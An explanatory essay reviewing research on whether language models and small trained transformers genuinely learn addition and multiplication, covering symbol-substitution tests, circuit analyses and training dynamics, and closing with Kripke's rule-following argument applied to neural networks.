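A pupil who understands column addition should be able to use it with any ten symbols. In *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this by replacing the digits 0 to 9 with the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, so that 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes dcce + dae = adaa. They published a revised version that November as *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*.

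The prompt told the models to write out their working. It gave them the complete table of single-symbol sums, instructions for column addition and two worked examples, but it did not mention digits. The numbers had up to 20 digits. With ordinary digits, where the models could also write out their working, most did well. With symbols, their accuracy collapsed:

| Model | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
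| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 56.0% |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy of 7.5% or less with symbols, but several models in its results scored higher. The two highest scores in this table belong to reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length before answering.

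Yan and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised patterns of digits instead of the rules of addition. But an answer counts only if every symbol in it is right, so small errors add up in long numbers. Their results by length for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, show how much this matters. The last column gives the score of an imaginary model that gets each column right 75% of the time, calculated for the middle of each range:

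| Length in digits | Digits | Symbols | 75% per column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 85.1% | 55.4% | 56% |
| 4–6 | 79.0% | 24.3% | 24% |
| 7–9 | 73.6% | 9.4% | 10% |
| 10–12 | 72.3% | 3.7% | 4% |
| 13–16 | 68.4% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 18–20 | 60.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The match is very close, which suggests that Qwen uses the column method with symbols at every length, but very unreliably. A model with no method for symbols would be unlikely to get more than half of the shortest sums right, as Qwen does. The trend is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because the paper reports elsewhere that Qwen gets only 0.6% of sums with symbols right overall, which is hard to reconcile with this breakdown.

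Shorter sums also gave very different results in *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, December 2025). The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3 and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek r1, on five sums with numbers of three to five digits. Each prompt listed a new symbol for every digit and for the plus and equals signs, then gave a sum in those symbols. The models could answer in digits or in the new symbols, and the prompt did not forbid written working.

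The symbols were sometimes words that spelled out a misleading sentence. In one prompt, 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", with "France" as the plus sign. The researchers ran each sum ten times, which gave 50 answers for each kind of sentence. The models got these percentages right:

| What the symbols spell | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
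| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

In De Leeuw and colleagues' test, GPT-4o got 94% of the sums right with meaningless letters, compared with 9.6% in Yan and colleagues' test. Both tests used unfamiliar symbols, so the symbols can't explain the difference. De Leeuw and colleagues used much shorter numbers, and the models in their test could translate the symbols back into digits, add as usual and report the result.

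The misleading sentences lowered accuracy even when the model recognised that it had to add. GPT-4o always attempted the sum, but it got fewer than half right when the symbols spelled a question with a one-word answer. A person who had translated the symbols would have an ordinary sum to do, whatever the words had meant, but the models evidently don't keep translating and adding as separate.

De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that written working may make this worse by repeating the misleading words. Only the two reasoning models answered the sentence instead of the sum. But o1 also had the highest accuracy overall, so written working does not generally make models worse at this task. The evidence is weak, because the test used only five sums and the phrase "answer in one word" is an instruction that a model could reasonably follow. GPT-4o and r1 also have identical scores in four of the five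 rows, which is an odd coincidence.

One objection to symbol tests in general is that new symbols change how a model reads the problem. The program that splits text into tokens, which developers fix before training, usually splits numbers in a regular way. But it may break a string such as "dcce" into irregular groups of letters, which the model has to separate before it can line up the columns. Yan and colleagues' test therefore measures spelling and careful copying as well as addition. De Leeuw and colleagues avoid some of this problem by putting spaces between their symbols.

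Another objection is that people would struggle too. Few adults could add two 20-digit numbers in unfamiliar letters without a mistake, but that wouldn't mean they don't know how to add. Hu and colleagues similarly point out that people copy the wrong digit or forget to carry in long sums. Still, a person with a pencil, the table and enough time could check each column and correct the mistakes. The models could also write out their working, and most still got more than four in five answers wrong. A fair comparison would need people's scores on the same sums.

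The models are also old. The newest in Yan and colleagues' test is an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025, and it did more than three times as well with symbols as any of the models not trained to reason at length. De Leeuw and colleagues also tried some of the misleading sentences on the newer o3, but they report only one answer, 9496 instead of 40896, which is too little to judge the model by. The low scores of 2024 models are therefore a poor guide to how models of late 2026 would do.

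Yan and colleagues also tested whether stating the rules helps with ordinary digits. They gave nine models instructions for column addition with worked examples, and used a separate model, Phi-4, to judge whether the nine handled carries correctly. With examples of three or four digits, all nine did worse than without instructions. Qwen2-7B's score for carries fell from 63% to 28%. But its score was 57% with examples of six or seven digits, so the choice of examples, rather than the rule, caused much of the drop. Phi-4's judgements are doubtful, since it marked many steps wrong for models whose final answers were nearly always right.

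Hu and colleagues found something similar when they gave GPT-3.5 rules in the prompt without training it. The rules helped it with base-9 addition, for which it had almost no method of its own, but made it worse at ordinary addition, where it already had one. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn their own way of adding from text, which may not combine well with the school method.

### Changing the order

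Addition is commutative, so A + B always equals B + A. Yan and colleagues counted the sums that a model consistently got right in one order and wrong in the other over ten attempts. Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771 such cases in a set of 100,000 problems, and Qwen2.5-14B had 278. Random variation between attempts is unlikely to explain these cases, because only consistent results were counted.

The models clearly do not treat the two numbers alike. This may be because a language model reads from left to right, so its vectors for the second number can draw on the first but not the other way round. However, the 1,771 cases are fewer than 2% of the problems, while Llama got about a fifth of all its answers wrong, so most of its errors need another explanation.

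A network can learn to ignore the order of the numbers in a sum if doing so helps it during training. Chang, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, trained the GPT-2 architecture from random weights on sums of six numbers modulo 7, 11 or 13. Each number was one token, and the model had to answer directly. Some sums appeared in only one order in training and were tested in others. For example, the model might be trained on 6 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 2, which equals 3 modulo 7, and tested on 2 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 6. Other test sums had an extra 0 inserted, which doesn't change the answer.

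With enough training, the model got more than 99% of both kinds right. It needed about 1,000 examples to learn to ignore zeros and between 10,000 and 20,000 to learn to ignore order. There are nearly three million ways to write such a sum modulo 13 without zeros, so the model had seen fewer than 1% of them. In the same training, the model also learned operations in which order matters, so it had learned when to ignore order.

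But the model may not have learned to add. Chang and colleagues included an invented operation that assigns each set of numbers a random result, which stays the same when the numbers are reordered. The results can't be calculated, yet the model did as well on it as on addition. It could succeed at both operations by memorising the result for each set and recognising the set in a new order.

This result is a counterexample to the claim that transformers cannot learn general properties of arithmetic. It is consistent with the failures in Llama, which had to compute its answers and had learned from text that was not designed to teach commutativity. It suggests that such failures come more from training than from the transformer design. A network can also learn one property of addition without learning the rest of the rule.

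### Longer numbers and different circuits

Column addition uses the same steps for four digits as for eight. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) examined the internals of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, to check whether it also uses the same steps for numbers of different lengths. They tested every combination of lengths from one to eight digits, with 1,000 sums for each. The model saw two worked examples of the same lengths, then answered directly. Its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and it did better when the longer number came first.

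They then used activation patching to measure how much each attention head contributed to the right answer for each combination of lengths. The important heads fell into three broad groups: one for numbers of equal length, one for sums in which at least one number had a single digit, and one for the rest. When one number had a single digit, the heads also differed depending on whether the longer number came first. The researchers conclude that Gemma switches between algorithms as the lengths change.

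The evidence for different algorithms is weaker than the evidence for different heads. Changing the lengths moves the digits, so a model might need different heads to fetch them but still combine them in the same way. Sun and colleagues did not patch the MLP layers separately because they assumed that those layers mainly retrieve facts, but in other language models, MLP neurons do much of the adding. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and leave identifying the algorithms to later work.

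Results from larger models leave the same question open. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests a formula that predicts how accuracy should fall as problems get longer if a model uses one procedure throughout. On ordinary addition, the formula fitted the results for DeepSeek and Gemini Flash but not for Gemini Pro, whose accuracy went up and down erratically. The researchers then used a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the models to split each number into a list of digits and work through them in writing. The formula then fitted the results for all three models.

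The researchers suggest that Gemini Pro normally uses different algorithms for different lengths. This is plausible, and the change under a fixed procedure supports it. But they saw only the answers, and a single procedure could also produce an uneven curve if it works better with some arrangements of tokens than others. Yan and colleagues likewise found models whose accuracy with digits fell and then rose again as the numbers got longer. They took this as a sign of memorisation, but a single procedure could produce that pattern too.

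More recent models still lose accuracy on long sums when they have to give only the answer. In tests by Bie and colleagues, every model fell well below full accuracy as the numbers grew, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. None of the other prompts the researchers tried made the models significantly more accurate.

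## Why does training lead away from the textbook procedure?

Training reduces a network's errors on its examples, and any procedure that gets those examples right does this equally well. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to sort four numbers drawn at random from 0 to 9,999. The network sorted new examples of this kind perfectly but got fewer than 10% right when the four numbers all had different lengths, as in 15, 4, 5303 and 920. Only about one random example in 57,000 has four different lengths, so the network could do almost perfectly without learning to compare lengths.

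Several procedures usually fit the training examples, and a network ends up with one that its layers can carry out and that many small changes to its weights can reach. An unfamiliar procedure therefore isn't evidence that training went wrong. The order in which a network learns skills gives some idea of which procedures are easy to reach.

### Addition from the leading digit down

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers and 10.6 million weights on a million sums of four numbers from 0 to 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. Each digit was one token. The network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, whereas a pupil would start with the units.

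The network still learned the thousands digit first when it was trained to write answers backwards, such as 0471 for 1740, so having to write that digit first probably doesn't explain the learning order. Writing backwards should make carrying easier, but the network took longer to learn the whole task. The learning order was the same for sums of two numbers, for networks with up to 100 million weights, and for Pythia-1B, a language model already trained on text. It changed slightly in a design that lets attention run in both directions within the text written so far, where the units eventually overtook the tens.

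Zhao and colleagues propose that a network first learns whatever correlates most directly with single digits of the input. They measure the correlation with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

The sum of two random single digits, a + b, is enough to show the idea. The tens digit of the answer is 1 if the sum is at least 10. That never happens if a is 0, and it happens nine times in ten if a is 9. In general, the chance is a/10, and the average over all values of a is 0.45. A yes-or-no event with probability 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.99 bits. Once a is known, the average uncertainty left is 0.71 bits, so

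I(a; tens digit) = 0.99 − 0.71 = 0.28 bits

By contrast, the mutual information between a and the units digit is zero, because the ten possible values of b make all ten units digits equally likely whatever a is. Once the carry is known, however, a provides an average of 0.42 bits of information about the units digit. For example, if a is 9 and there is no carry, b must be 0 and the units digit must be 9.

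Zhao and colleagues prove that sums of four random numbers follow the same pattern. The hundreds digit of an input number is correlated with the thousands digit of the answer, but no single input digit is correlated with any of the answer's lower three digits. Each of those three digits becomes correlated with the input digits in its own column once the carry out of that column is known. A network that has learned the thousands digit has begun to represent a carry, which may make the next digit learnable. During training, the loss dropped sharply when the network's predictions picked up these correlations.

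The units digit of the sum is harder to learn than it looks, because although it depends on only four input digits, knowing three of them gives no information about it. The network has to combine all four correctly before its error on that digit falls, whereas a rough idea of the leading digits helps with the thousands straight away.

If a network needs to learn the top digit before it can learn the others, then corrupting that digit in the training data should keep it from learning them. The researchers trained a network on reversed answers in which a random digit from 0 to 3 replaced the correct thousands digit. After hundreds of thousands of steps, its error on the other three digits was still about 90%, no better than guessing. The thousands digit comes last in a reversed answer, so the network never sees it while writing the others. The random digits must therefore have kept the network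 from developing something internally that it needs to compute the other three.

To check whether the random digits had simply disrupted training, the researchers restored the correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the error calculation. Errors on the lower digits stayed near 90% for 800,000 steps. This is strong evidence that the digits depend on one another during training, though not that they form a strict chain. When the researchers randomised the tens digit instead, the network still learned the units. With answers in the usual order, randomising the hundreds digit slowed learning of the lower digits about fivefold but did not prevent it.

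The network's errors also show that it approaches the answer by estimation. Early in training, its answers were often wrong by hundreds. By about 60,000 steps, the remaining errors were mostly within 20. At each stage, the errors roughly followed a bell curve centred on zero. If language models learned addition in a similar way and stopped before their estimates became exact, that would explain Wen and colleagues' evidence that these models estimate their carries.

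However, the order of learning does not show what procedure the network ended up with. The trained network got 95.2% of sums right when every column produced the largest possible carry, so it had learned a good deal about carrying. Zhao and colleagues did not examine its internal computations.

### Half-learned skills that interfere

Learning several skills at once can also make a network temporarily worse at one of them. To compare two four-digit numbers, a person finds the first digit that differs and ignores the rest. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to answer with >, < or =, then tested it on pairs that differed in one digit, such as 9157 and 1157. It soon learned to compare the thousands digits, got worse at this around step 200, and later recovered. It got worse while it was learning to answer "=" for identical numbers, so the three matching digits probably biased it towards that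 answer.

In sorting, the interference lasted, even though the researchers used training examples with a better mix of lengths and many numbers that were close together. The network sometimes combined parts of two numbers on the list into numbers that were not on it. For example, it might turn 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. Here 6589 comes first by its hundreds digit, but 6682 would come first by its units digit alone. When the two digits conflicted in this way, 6.6% of the answers contained mixed numbers, compared with 3.6% when they agreed.

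The mixing disappeared when the two numbers had different tens digits, as in 6589 and 6672. After writing a digit that both numbers share, the network may continue with the digits of the wrong number. A pupil might put two numbers in the wrong order, but would be unlikely to invent new ones.

### The middle digits of a product

Networks learn the digits of the answer in a different order for multiplication than for addition. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the networks learned the answer's digits from both ends towards the middle. In multiplication, unlike addition, knowing one input digit can narrow down the units digit of the answer. For example, any whole number times 5 ends in 0 or 5.

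Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found the same pattern in two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained further to multiply numbers of three to five digits. The models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits of the longer answers fell to about 10%.

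To explain this, they measured how well a few input digits predict each digit of the answer. In 48 × 39 = 1872, the final 2 depends only on 8 × 9 = 72. The first digit of a product is nearly as easy to predict. For 93 × 47, the leading digits 9 and 4 place the product between 3,600 and 4,851, so it must start with 3 or 4. But the 7 in 1872 comes from adding 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the carry of 7 from the units, which gives 67. Leaving out any one of these gives a different digit.

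Deng and colleagues conclude that language models learn a series of increasingly complex shortcuts instead of an algorithm. Their accuracy curve is weak evidence for this, because a model that had partly learned the textbook procedure would also get the first and last digits right before the middle ones. The curve does show which parts of the task are hard to learn.

They also trained models to write out multiplication by four historical methods. The standard school method was evidently not the easiest for these models to learn. It did worst of the four, with 86.3% of answers right, though models that wrote no working got only 73.1%. Repeated addition reached 91.3% with the same number of steps as the school method. Egyptian multiplication, which works by doubling, reached 98.3% but used more steps.

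### Why ordinary training stalls

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared networks that fail at multiplication with networks of the same design that succeed. They trained transformers from random weights to multiply two four-digit numbers, writing the units digit first. Trained only on questions and answers, a two-layer network got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole products. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost at once and the third-lowest later, but it never learned the middle four.

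Those digits depend on many parts of the input. Each column of a product has a running sum:

running sum = products of digit pairs that belong to the column + carry from the column to the right

In each column, the answer digit is the last digit of the running sum, and the remaining digits are carried to the next column. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2 × 4 = 8, then 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 (carried) = 4, which gives 408. With two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on ten products, four in its own column and six through carries.

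After the network learned the easy digits, only the middle digits still produced errors, and further training did not reduce them. Bai and colleagues call this a local optimum, a state that small changes to the weights cannot improve although a much better state exists. When they changed one input digit at a time, some digits that should have affected the network's scores for the middle digits did not. A 12-layer network stalled in the same way.

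The successful network had the same two layers but a different training schedule. At first its examples included written steps, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens of these steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The network then got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

Its attention heads collect the digit pairs to be multiplied in two stages. In the first layer, a head typically attends to one digit from each number and stores a blend of them at the current position. In the second layer, other heads retrieve the stored pairs needed for the next answer digit. For example, two of the pairs needed for the answer's hundreds digit are tens × tens and units × hundreds. The network stores both at the position of the second number's hundreds digit, where a second-layer head retrieves them.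 A blend identifies which two digits the network has to multiply, but Bai and colleagues did not trace the step that multiplies them.

A probe could read the running sum from this network much more accurately than from the one that failed. The researchers therefore tried teaching the running sum directly. They attached a simple linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and trained the network to make it match the running sum at each answer digit. The total loss became

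loss = error on the answer + λ × squared error on the running sum

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The network saw no written working, but it now learned the middle digits.

| Layers | Training | Whole products right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Answers only | less than 1% |
| 12 | Answers only | about 1% |
| 2 | Written working, gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 | Answers and running sums | 99% |

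The researchers gave the network a good deal of help by specifying that it should hold the running sum, which is part of the textbook procedure, though they didn't specify how to compute it. Milder changes can help too, such as the spaces between digits in Satariyan and colleagues' network. Bai and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a model with two billion weights reached 95% after ordinary training, so the stall, though common, is not inevitable.

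### Why modular addition produces circles

Training stalls on multiplication without finding a complete solution. In modular addition, it reliably finds one based on circles, or waves, although other weights would also give every answer correctly. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains this preference for waves using the margin. For one sum, the margin is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score. For a network, it is the smallest such gap over all sums. Larger weights widen every gap, so comparing margins only makes sense between networks with the same total size of weights.

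When training includes a very weak penalty on large weights, the best network under that penalty has close to the largest possible margin. Morwani and colleagues worked out what such a network must look like. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input, trained on the complete addition table for a prime p. The network needs at least 4(p − 1) neurons, and the penalty has to measure the size of the weights in a particular way. Every neuron in a network with the largest margin then uses a single frequency k, with weights of the form

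cos(2πka/p + θ₁), cos(2πkb/p + θ₂) and cos(2πkc/p + θ₃), where θ₁ + θ₂ = θ₃

for the two inputs a and b and each possible answer c, all multiplied by the same constant.

A neuron's contribution at each frequency is the product of three strengths, one for each input and one for the output, while the penalty limits the sum of their squares. If a neuron splits its weight equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 1/√2 of its former value, so each product falls to about 0.35 of its former value. Together the two products give only 0.71 of what a single frequency would, so concentrating on one frequency produces a larger contribution for the same penalty.

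Networks trained under these conditions came very close to the predicted form. Networks with the more common ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty came fairly close: a typical neuron had about 90% of its strength at one frequency.

The theorem also requires the network as a whole to use every available frequency, which is 56 for p = 113. Nanda and colleagues' transformer relied on five. McCracken and colleagues found only one network that learned all the frequencies, and its design was close to the theorem's. So the theorem explains why neurons use waves, but not why transformers need so few frequencies. Because it assumes training on the whole table, it also cannot explain how a network gets unseen sums right.

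### Why a general solution replaces stored answers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) address that second question in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Even after a network gets every training example right, raising the correct answer's score still reduces the loss, so minimizing the loss pushes the weights up while weight decay pushes them down. A circuit that produces a high score from small weights, which Varma and colleagues call efficient, does well under both pressures.

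A circuit that stores answers needs larger weights for every example it adds, while a general circuit doesn't, because it already gives the right answer to new examples. The storing circuit should therefore be more efficient when the training set is very small, and the general circuit when it is large. If the network learns the storing circuit faster than the general one, it will memorise first and generalise later, which produces the delay known as grokking.

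The researchers tested this on addition modulo 113. To measure storage alone, they trained networks on random answers, which have no rule to find. These networks needed larger weights to reach the same score when trained on more examples. Networks that used the general circuit did not, although results varied considerably between runs.

They also predicted that a network could lose a general solution. They took networks that had learned the full table and kept training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, the networks went back to storing answers and got almost all the other sums wrong, although nothing in the smaller set contradicted the rule. The threshold stayed the same at different strengths of weight decay, as they had predicted. At least six of 200 new networks trained near the threshold settled at middling accuracy on unseen sums, apparently with a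 mixture of the storing and general circuits.

Predictions this specific are good evidence for the theory in this setting. But networks sometimes show the same delay without any weight decay, and Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that something else in training also favours small weights. The theory also explains only why training favours general solutions over stored answers. Column addition and rotation both work on every sum, so some other factor must determine which one a network learns.

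### Shortcuts through step-by-step processes

One such factor is the shape of the transformer, which has few layers but works on many positions at once. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how it handles processes that seem to require one step after another. An automaton reads symbols one at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule:

new state = rule(old state, next symbol)

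Column addition works this way. The state is the carry, and each symbol is the pair of digits in the next column.

An automaton normally takes 100 steps to process 100 symbols, but a transformer may have only a few layers. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can always get the same result with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the number of symbols. It does this by working out the combined effect of neighbouring steps, then combining those results in turn, as Quirke and colleagues' small networks do when they compute carries in parallel.

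A fixed number of layers is enough to simulate many automata on inputs of any length, though the layers may have to grow wider. One of these automata computes the carry in addition. To find the carry into a column, attention only has to locate the nearest column to the right whose total is not 9 and check whether that total is 10 or more.

Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than the process has steps. They proved that exact shortcuts exist, but the ones that networks learn may not be exact. They trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind, although training was often unstable.

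These networks did much worse on unfamiliar sequences. One task was to tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, which a step-by-step method can do by switching between "odd" and "even" at each 1. The transformers seem to have counted all the 1s and then converted the count to "odd" or "even", because their accuracy fell on sequences with counts that were rare in training. It also fell on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which applies the same step to each symbol in turn, stayed perfectly accurate on both kinds of sequence.

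A transformer learned the step-by-step method when researchers trained it to write down each state and made its attention favour recent tokens. It also stayed perfectly accurate on longer sequences. Without those changes, a transformer can fit its training examples with a shallower method, and ordinary training does not favour the slower step-by-step method.

### Unable to express, or unable to find?

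A network can fail at a task because no setting of its weights would solve it, or because training does not find a setting that would. Liu and colleagues prove an example of the first kind, assuming a widely believed conjecture about circuits. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, limited precision and a reasonable width cannot keep track of the order of five objects through a long enough series of swaps, if the swaps can put the objects in any order.

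Addition is not a task of that kind. A network that handled one column per layer would run out of layers on long numbers, so it could not complete the textbook procedure in a single pass, but a network could still use the parallel one. Quirke and colleagues' experiments fit this well. Extra examples of long carry chains were enough for most of their two-layer addition networks but not for their one-layer network, so one layer was probably too few.

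General language models have dozens of layers, so their unreliable carries more likely come from training than from too little depth. In a sum of two random numbers, a column totals 9 one time in ten. A model that uses one column to the right can therefore determine the carry in 90% of cases, and one that uses two can do so in 99%. Each further column corrects only a tenth as many errors as the one before, so training has fewer and fewer errors to learn from. Adding extra examples with long carry chains worked in small networks, which supports this explanation, but none of these studies tested it by retraining a large language model.

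The evidence is more direct for four-digit multiplication. Two of Bai and colleagues' training methods produced the solution in a two-layer model, so that design can express it. Ordinary training did not produce it, even with ten more layers. They tested only four-digit numbers, so two layers may still be too few for longer ones.

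## What does it take to understand a rule?

Ginsborg's *Wittgenstein on Going On* retells Ludwig Wittgenstein's story about a pupil who learns to write number series on command. Told to write the series for "+2", the pupil gets it right up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to look at how he began, and he answers that he went on in the same way.

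The pupil may have taken "+2" to mean "add 2 up to 1000, and 4 after that". This rule fits everything he wrote before 1000 as well as the teacher's does. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025), a philosophy teacher's essay, gives a similar example in which a child continues 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111 because her rule is to list the solutions of (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7)(x − 111) = 0. Such an equation exists for any list and any next number.

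### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke turned this problem into an argument about addition. Suppose a person has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called quus, which matches addition for all the sums this person has ever done:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

An imaginary sceptic suggests that the person has always meant quus by "plus", and should therefore answer 5 to 68 + 57. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but questions whether the person's "+" ever stood for the sum.

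The suggestion is absurd, but the sceptic asks which fact about the person makes it false. The person's past answers don't make it false, because they fit both functions. An instruction the person learned doesn't help either. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the person might say that adding means making two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can reply that by "count" the person meant "quount", which matches counting only for heaps of the sizes met so far. The sceptic can make the same reply about column addition, since "carry" might have an equally odd meaning. Each rule needs another rule to interpret it, and so on without end.

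Kripke's sceptic goes through ten kinds of fact in this way and concludes that no fact settles what the person meant, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can find out. Kripke called the conclusion "insane and intolerable", and philosophers have looked for ways to avoid it ever since.

### Dispositions, simplicity and practice

One reply is that someone who means addition is disposed to say 125 when asked for 68 + 57, even if nobody has ever asked. But some numbers are so long that a person would die before reaching the end of them, so the person has no disposition to add them. A function that matches addition for all shorter numbers and gives 5 for the rest fits every disposition the person has.

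The philosopher Simon Blackburn answered that a thing can have dispositions for situations that will never occur. A glass, for example, is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it will never get there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would still be the same kind of object there, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such large numbers. We could learn nothing about the actual person from the answers of a being with that brain.

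This reply also has trouble explaining mistakes. Smith, an imaginary character in the same encyclopedia article, always gets carrying wrong and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions determine meaning, Smith is correctly computing a function other than addition. Jared Warren proposes counting only the answers people reliably give when they are clear-headed. Critics reply that this excludes quus only if one already assumes that a clear-headed person who gives the sum is answering correctly. Kripke's main complaint is that a disposition describes what someone will answer, not what they should answer given what they mean.

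Another reply is that addition is the simpler hypothesis. David Lewis argued that quaddition is less natural because it does different things in different cases, so a person with no intention of treating large numbers differently means addition. The usual objection is that people know what they mean by "+" without comparing hypotheses about themselves. Boghossian also doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Neural networks make this doubt more concrete, because small transformers reliably learn to do modular addition by rotation on several circles, a procedure that looks complicated to most people. A procedure that is simple for one kind of system may therefore not be simple for another.

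Kripke's answer, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for a fact that settles what someone means. People may say that Jones means addition by "+" if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and if his mistakes are not bizarre. A shopkeeper and a customer who count apples in the same way need nothing more than this agreement. Blackburn objects that a community also has only finitely many dispositions, so its members could all be following a quus-like rule. Peter Hacker and Gordon Baker argue that one person's regular practice is enough for following a rule, even without a community.

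Other philosophers reject the question. John McDowell argues that the sceptic wrongly assumes people must interpret a rule before they can follow it. On this view, training in a practice enables a person to apply the rule without interpreting it first. But this leaves open what makes one way of applying the rule correct.

### What the weights settle

Kripke's sceptic allows any fact about a person as evidence, but nobody can inspect a brain as closely as researchers can inspect a network. A network's weights determine its output for every input it can receive, so researchers can find its answer to 68 + 57 by running it. For a network that adds numbers from 0 to 112, they can check every pair.

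The weights also help to distinguish procedures that give the same answers. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs, and whose answers might fit both a rule about pointed and floppy ears and a rule about the shape of the pupils. Budding distinguishes conforming to a rule from having tacit knowledge of it, which requires an internal structure that causes the behaviour. The network has tacit knowledge of the ear rule if changing what it represents about ears changes its answers as the rule predicts. Similarly, a network that computed quaddition would need something inside it that responds differently once a number reaches 57, and researchers could look for it.

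A network's weights do not determine which of its outputs count as mistakes. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains Kripke's argument about machines using "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero above it. Every physical machine eventually breaks down, so none gives the right product for every pair of numbers. Saying that the machine would multiply if it never malfunctioned does not settle the matter, because to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do. The same object can malfunction as a multiplier while working perfectly as an implementation of another program. The designer's intention settles which program counts for a pocket calculator, but a brain has no such designer.

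Neural networks fall between these cases, because people choose the task while training sets the weights. When GPT-2 failed on sums that Hu and colleagues had left out of its training, its weights determined its answers, but those answers were errors only because the researchers wanted addition. Looking for the standard for correct answers in the training process, which selects weights for the answers they produce, brings back the original problem, because the training sums are also a finite record that fits many functions.

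Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a small addition to the standard account of physical computation answers Kripke without circular reasoning. Even if he is right, it is still undetermined which operation some networks perform. For example, multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 113 has the same table as addition modulo 112 once the symbols are relabelled. A network trained only on arbitrary symbols could be doing either, and its weights don't determine which. A language model's number tokens are less ambiguous, because the model also uses them for months, hours and prices.

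These sceptical doubts rarely matter in practice. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that schools examine children and manufacturers test chips without resolving them. Such tests give enough assurance for everyday purposes. The remaining question is what they should test for.

### Five criteria and two networks

The least demanding criterion is that a network gives the right outputs. A stricter one comes from W. V. Quine, who distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that the rule guides. Quine imagined a Danish town where half the boys learn one system of English grammar at school and half learn another that allows the same sentences. They all end up speaking alike, so both systems fit every boy's speech, but each system guides only the boys who learned it.

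The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set a standard called strong equivalence for computer models of the mind. The model must go through the same steps as a person, using the same basic operations, not just produce the same answers. Two other criteria are familiar from classrooms. A pupil who understands a rule should be able to state and justify it, and should be able to apply it to new cases and correct mistakes.

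The table applies these criteria to the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, and to Llama3-8B, in which Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics. The Llama entries describe its single-step answers, except where they mention written text.

| Criterion | Rotation network | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | Yes, for all numbers from 0 to 112 | Usually, for short numbers |
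| Guided by a rule | By rotation | By many numerical patterns, perhaps organised into a procedure |
| Same steps as column addition | No | No |
| States and justifies the rule | No, it has no words | Can describe the school method in text, but does not add that way |
| Applies the rule to new cases | Yes, within its range | Often, but less reliably for longer numbers |
| Corrects its errors | No | Only if it writes more text |

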